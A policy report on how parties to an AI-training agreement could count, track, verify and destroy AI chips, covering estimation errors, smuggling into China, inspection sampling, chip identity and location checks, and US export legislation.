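Nvidia has provided one direct check on the estimates. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, differ by only 2 per cent because the Hopper estimate is too high and the Blackwell estimate is too low. But a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so in H100-equivalents the estimate is about 850,000 too low, an error of 7 per cent.

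Simple mistakes can cause errors just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its count for "Other" owners. Correcting this removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total.

Factory records can help estimate chip production without relying on sales. Most AI chips need three scarce components: advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and CoWoS packaging, which joins the silicon to the memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the wafers and does nearly all the packaging, and three companies make most of the memory. An inspector could use these companies' records to calculate how many chips the components would make, then compare that with the number sold. The method resembles the uranium balance that inspectors used in South Africa.

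Epoch AI has tried a public version of this check for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It starts with its own estimates of chip sales, calculates the components those chips required, and subtracts these from analysts' estimates of total supply. Any error in the sales estimates carries over into the result. For 2025, Epoch AI finds almost no chance that the four companies used more than the total supply of packaging, and about a 5 per cent chance that they did so for memory. The check can reveal a sales estimate that is far too high, but it cannot show that no chips are missing.

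Other companies used some of the leftover components and some remain in stock. Idle capacity and errors in the estimates also contribute to the gap, so not all of it represents hidden chips. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies' purchases left about 38 per cent of the memory supply unexplained. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect, but that memory could still be used to make AI chips later.

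Even complete factory records would leave some doubt about how many working chips exist, because many chips fail during manufacturing. Suppose a factory made 10 million chips and reported that 80 per cent of them worked. If the true figure were 81 per cent, it would have 100,000 working chips that its records listed as scrap.

Customs records have similar gaps. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Countries can also classify or attribute the same shipment differently, so a gap in trade data justifies examining the shipments but cannot prove smuggling.

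Satellite images and electricity data can help find chips that are missing from sales records. Epoch AI used images, permits and company documents to locate facilities with 15 per cent of the world's stock, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten examined the limits of such methods. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has rows of cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it.

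A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and draws about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. Someone hiding a larger site could disguise its cooling equipment or put it inside another industrial plant. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

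### Smuggled, stored and Chinese-made chips

Smuggling makes it harder to know where chips are, but it need not change the total, because smuggled Nvidia chips are already counted in Nvidia's sales. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The table gives three estimates of how many H100-equivalents smugglers brought into China, with 90 per cent ranges. The figures are from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which converts the earlier estimates to the same unit. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

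| Estimate | During 2024 | Total by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure into 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Western and Russian estimates of the Soviet arsenal similarly repeated each other.

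Some of the evidence comes from sellers. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, or the same chips as another seller.

Epoch AI also added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half came from a single American case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. The total would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of the smuggled chips, and 2.8 million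 if they had found 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and uses 25 per cent as its central assumption.

Epoch AI's list also includes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found about 86,000. Comparing this inventory with the reported imports revealed that about 50,000 chips might be missing, but not where they had gone.

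Governments may soon have better records of where chips go. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. American buyers are exempt if the exporter reports their shipments every month. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule fully. In an earlier article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk could only hope that the US government had a credible secret estimate of China's chips.

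Chips in storage are another gap. Epoch AI's headline figures omit unsold stock and count chips when the maker delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers. Installing them can then take weeks or months. At the sales rate of late 2025, a one-month delay would leave about 1.5 million H100-equivalents delivered but not yet running. These chips would draw no power and produce no heat for a satellite to detect.

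Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use from its total of 20.2 million. If owners had scrapped 1 per cent of that total without keeping records, about 200,000 chips would appear to be missing although nobody had hidden any. An inspector who treated every missing chip as a violation would accuse honest owners.

Chinese production is small but especially hard to check from outside. Huawei shipped an estimated 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the true quarterly figure were 50 per cent higher, that would add 264,000 H100-equivalents over a year at the same rate. Epoch AI's total leaves out some other makers' chips, including those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it thinks are far fewer than those of Google and Amazon.

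### How many hidden chips would matter

The argument for starting with an inventory is that unless the parties can verify the total number of chips, they can't rule out undeclared ones. Enough undeclared chips for a prohibited training run could defeat the agreement. The parties therefore need to show that there are fewer than that, and production records may not be accurate enough to do so.

The parties might be able to control future chips without knowing how many there are. Makers could design a chip to stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, so that a hidden chip would eventually become useless. Many existing chips lack the security features this requires. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could add a control device to existing chips, but they would have to find the chips first.

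A sceptic could also argue that a large remainder may be harmless if it is widely scattered. Vendors in China described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a million chips in thousands of small lots cannot easily work together on one training run. How much protection this gives depends on where the agreement sets its limit. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. If it achieves half of that in practice, as MIRI's researchers assume in their cost estimates, the time needed for a training run is

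days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 86,400).

The table applies this to the training limits in four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

| Training limit | Proposed by | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year | Time needed with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | 32 | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 320 | 28 hours |
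| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 32,000 | 116 days |

With a limit of 10^27, scattered lots of 300 chips would pose little danger unless their owners could link about a hundred lots. With a limit of 10^24, a single lot could break the rule in about 40 days. One such violation might not be a disaster, since companies have already released models trained with four or five times as much computation. MIRI's researchers set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better training methods keep increasing what a given amount can achieve.

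The size of the smallest dangerous remainder determines how accurately the parties must know the total. If the stock is N chips and the estimate could be wrong by a fraction e, as many as e × N chips could be hidden. To keep that number below a dangerous quantity T, the error must be less than T/N. With a stock of 20.2 million and a dangerous quantity of 100,000,

100,000 ÷ 20,200,000 = 0.5 per cent.

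If the stock has grown to 42 million chips, the error must be below 0.24 per cent, or about 100,000 chips. The CIA's estimate of Soviet warheads was off by about 17 per cent, and the same error in a stock of 20.2 million chips would be 3.4 million. If the dangerous quantity is 1,000 chips, which is enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, the parties would need to know the 20.2 million total to within 0.005 per cent.

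Public estimates are much less accurate than this. The next table compares the main uncertainties with a dangerous quantity of 100,000. The uncertainties overlap, so they cannot be added.

| Uncertainty | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate compared with Nvidia's stated shipments | 850,000 | 8.5 |
| Mistake corrected in April 2026 | About 1 million | 10 |
| Chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be impossible to trace | About 1 million | 10 |
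| Width of the range for smuggling into China | 1.3 million | 13 |
| Width of the range for Google's own chips | 1.4 million | 14 |

Epoch AI has to infer chip sales from revenue, whereas Nvidia can look them up, so inspectors with access to company records could make much better estimates than outside researchers. They could compare the records of TSMC, the memory makers, the server assemblers and the buyers, and anyone hiding a large number of chips would have to falsify several sets consistently. By contrast, a single government's ministries and armed services held all of Moscow's warhead records.

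This works best for chips made in Taiwan and sold on the open market. Huawei's production records are in China, where the government could help conceal chips. Beijing would similarly doubt American records. Nearly three quarters of the world's computing power is in the United States, and Google was the only direct customer for its own chips until 2026. Nvidia's records might not resolve those doubts either. ChinaTalk reported in November 2026 that a scandal at the company over diverted chips was still unresolved.

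The parties could also set a separate target for each country. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including those that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled in. Ruling out 100,000 hidden chips there would require an error below 5.6 per cent, rather than 0.5 per cent, but the range for smuggling alone is 1.3 million wide, or about 70 per cent of the Chinese total.

The parties could also look for hidden sites directly rather than rely on records alone. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw roughly 100 megawatts, and satellites would probably find it unless its owner took great care to disguise it. If the dangerous quantity were that large, physical detection could therefore make up for some error in the records. It would help much less with a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, and detecting a quantity that small would also require the most accurate records.

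Production records are more promising for chips not yet made. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, because so few companies can make the components. Older chips would still be in use when tracking began, but Epoch AI estimates that they typically last three to six years. If tracking had begun at the end of 2025, most of the uncertainty about earlier chips would be gone by the early 2030s. In the meantime, better training methods could reduce the number of hidden chips needed to build a dangerous model.

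## Confirming that AI chips arrive and are destroyed

Inspectors can follow a declared chip much more easily than they can find an undeclared one, for example when a country collects 10,000 H100s from small data centres, sends them to a monitored facility and later destroys them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require small clusters to move to monitored facilities, while most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of the moved chips would still own them and use them remotely.

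### Records before the move

Under the draft treaty, a country would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and update the register every 90 days. It would announce any move at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the transfer. For moves across a border, both countries would agree with that body on the route, custody and receipt.

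Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an inspector at the destination can confirm that the right chips are there only with a record of which chips to expect. Export filings held by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, are a poor substitute because they show what a customer has received over time, not what a site holds today.

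A useful list of the 10,000 H100s would give each chip's serial number, the server it came from, whether it works, and the number of the seal on its crate. The chip maker should supply a separate list from its sales records, because an owner would find it harder to keep a chip off two lists than one.

### Checking identity on arrival

Serial numbers are quick to check but easy to copy, so an inspector who checks nothing else can mistake a replica for the real device. According to the 2026 indictment in the Supermicro smuggling case, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced the missing servers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

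A cryptographic check is harder to fool. A recent AI chip contains a secret key, and its maker keeps a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A replica cannot produce the signature, and a recording of an earlier answer would not work because the number changes each time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen chips and the cryptographic test to confirm the result.

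Someone with a well-equipped laboratory might still extract the key and install it in a decoy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead. In the test, a chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The maker records the results for several secret starting values before selling the chip, and an inspector later repeats the test with one of those values.

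Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better of two runs did so every time. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport and temperature changes, or that nobody could simulate them. Inspectors would also need some other way to establish the identity of a chip already in use before they could record its fingerprint.

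Both tests need a working chip with its power on, so neither helps while the chips are in crates. Numbered seals can show whether anyone opened a crate during the journey. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. But an intact seal shows only that nobody has opened the crate since it was sealed, so inspectors would need to test the chips before packing as well as after arrival.

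### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to test all 10,000 chips. If 1 per cent are missing or fake, each random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a genuine chip. The chance that *n* checks all do so is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 per cent when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.

About 300 checks therefore give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing or fake chip. The exact number of checks needed for this consignment is slightly lower, because inspectors would not check the same chip twice.

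| Missing or fake chips among 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Three hundred checks would also detect a 1 per cent shortfall among a million chips, but that shortfall would be 10,000 chips. The number of checks needed to detect a fixed number of missing chips in a much larger stock is roughly three times the stock divided by the number missing. Finding a shortfall of 1,000 in a declared stock of 20.2 million would take about 60,000 checks.

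These figures assume that checks always recognise a fake. If they missed half the fakes they examined, inspectors would need about 600 checks to detect a 1 per cent shortfall. If the fingerprint test also wrongly rejected 1.2 per cent of genuine chips, a sample of 300 would produce three or four false alarms, about as many as the number of actual fakes in the sample.

The owner must also be unable to predict which chips will be checked, or it could borrow chips from another site before the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to prevent this without visiting the site. The authorities would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should cause little disruption.

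This sampling cannot find undeclared chips, because inspectors draw the sample from the declared list. If the country had kept another 1,000 H100s in a warehouse, inspectors could test all 10,000 declared chips and find nothing wrong. Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake in Iraq, where their reliance on inspecting particular facilities was one reason they missed a secret weapons programme before 1991.

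Inspectors could do better by drawing serial numbers from the maker's sales records and asking the owners to produce those chips. That could expose chips an owner had left off the register, but not chips the maker had also left out of its records. Informants might reveal those. Mangalorean.com reports in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* that senators have approved rewarding people who provide information about illegal chip exports with 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The bill still needed the House's approval.

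### Location checks and US law

After installation, inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by measuring how long it takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to go there and back. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network delays could also cause it.

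Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the software at under $1 million, and of the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that an owner could route signals over unusually fast connections to make a distant chip seem closer, or take control of a server. Combining the method with fingerprints is also difficult because Tee and Happel's test takes about 2.9 seconds. Someone who ran it 1 per cent faster than expected would gain 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back.

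Nvidia introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because customers could choose whether to install it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). NVIDIA (2026) published a technical introduction to the software on 11 May. On 30 November the company said it would require the software at foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

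The software covers more than 100,000 chips. If they were all Blackwells, 100,000 would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 1 per cent of the world's estimated stock at the end of 2025. The software runs on H100s, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it includes cryptographic identity checks only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect. Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive every user's location data.

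US law did not yet require such checks in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require safeguards against the diversion of exported AI chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill.

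The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is looser than the location verification requirement that Avellar and Grunewald describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that also allows periodic audits at the customer's site. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version would not force companies to install location tracking. The department would have a year after enactment to impose the safeguards.

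The act would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that Congress should require these records because they could help verify a later treaty. The argument is sound because inspectors would then have a list that did not come from the chips' owners.

Companies have disputed whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could track chips. The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its software abroad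 supports his account.

Even a strict law of this kind would cover only exported chips, not those in American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI computing power.

### Witnessing destruction

Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Chips fail often enough for this to matter. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, about 91,000 chips would be discarded each year from a stock of 20.2 million. If nobody watched their disposal, owners could report working chips as broken and divert them.

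The draft treaty leaves the method of destruction to a later annex. Inspectors could plausibly check the seals, test a random sample of chips, and watch the whole consignment until a shredder had broken up the processors and memory. They would also record the serial numbers on a certificate. A cryptographic test would not work on broken chips, so inspectors might compare X-rays of them with X-rays of a genuine chip. Contractors already shred computer hard drives, so destroying the chips is probably easier than preventing anyone from swapping them between the test and the shredder.

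Inspectors could examine a chip more freely than a warhead, without needing an information barrier. They could also buy a chip of the same model and take it apart. Owners mainly want to protect their data and AI models, which are usually on separate storage drives. A chip's main memory loses its contents without power, so an owner could keep the drives and hand over the chips. Inspections of a working data centre are more sensitive, and Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access at some sites.

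Destroying chips does little if factories can quickly replace them. At the sales rate of late 2025, makers could replace the computing power of 10,000 H100s in about five hours. The draft treaty would therefore track chips from the start of manufacturing and halt production at plants that inspectors could not monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the custody of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

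The table shows how mature each method is. The ratings for documents, serial numbers, video and random returns come from Avellar and Grunewald, who rated these methods for export controls.

| Method | Maturity in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Relatively established | Forgery |
| Serial numbers checked on site | Established | Replicas with copied labels |
| Live video of the site | Relatively established | AI-generated video |
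| Random return requests | Novel | Need a central register of chips |
| Numbered seals | Established in nuclear inspections | Do not show what is in the crate |
| Cryptographic identity | Available on recent chips | Someone may extract the key |
| Hardware fingerprint | Tested on 24 chips | Unproven at scale or against cheating |
| Signal delay | Early prototype on H100s; Nvidia has its own version | Does not work in transit or storage |
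| Witnessed destruction | Proposed | No agreed method |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

### States that send their chips abroad

The draft treaty would mostly have countries consolidate chips within their own borders, but a small state might send its chips to another country's facility. Ukraine's experience suggests which rights such a state should secure before doing so. Applying that experience to chips is an inference, and Scher and colleagues do not propose it.

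| What happened to Ukraine | What to agree before shipping chips |
|---|---|
| Russian generals described no list of serial numbers that Ukraine could check in Russia | The sender keeps a list of serial numbers and public keys |
| Its officers watched loading, but nobody described access on arrival | The sender attaches its own seals and watches the unloading |
| Russia promised supervision of dismantlement, but a Ukrainian general says it kept observers outside | The agreement names the destruction sites, the observers and the records they may see |
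| Two agreements set different tasks for the same deadline | One text defines both arrival and destruction |

A state has the most leverage before it ships anything, and can keep some by sending the chips in instalments. If it sent the 10,000 H100s in ten equal lots and shipped each only after confirming that the previous one had arrived, it would never be waiting to confirm the arrival of more than 1,000 chips. After the last lot it would have no chips left to withhold, so it could arrange for a third party to hold a payment or deposit from the receiving state until observers had witnessed the destruction.

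If the chips needed regular licences to run, the sender could also stop issuing them when the receiving state refused access. Many existing chips cannot support this securely, so for now a deposit is more practical.

### Moving quickly or waiting for an inventory

Scher and colleagues would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, without waiting for an agreed inventory. Their draft allows 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the limit of 16, although, according to an appendix, the smallest ones are not expected to be registered until the second year.

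The strongest argument for moving quickly is that most chips are in a few large data centres, which inspectors can find without a complete count. Monitoring those chips would make them unavailable for secret training, however many others existed. Inspectors could build the inventory during consolidation by recording serial numbers. Waiting for a complete inventory would also leave more chips to count, since the stock is growing quickly, and the warhead talks of the 1990s suggest that the wait could be long.

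The strongest argument for waiting is that the parties could lose their bargaining power, as Washington did once the tactical warheads were in Russia. A country that had opened its large data centres could claim to have done its part and refuse to open its factory records. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidating in stages may give states more opportunities to hide chips. Hidden chips would also become more valuable as other chips came under control. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would be a tiny share of the total, but it could give its owner a decisive lead if everyone else had stopped training.

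Moving quickly makes more sense for the large data centres, because leaving them unmonitored would not help anyone find hidden chips. But the parties could still insist on getting the most useful records first. Chip makers and server companies already keep sales records and could give inspectors copies before any chip moved, even if the parties had not agreed on a total number of chips. If a government blocked this, the others would find out while they still controlled their own chips.
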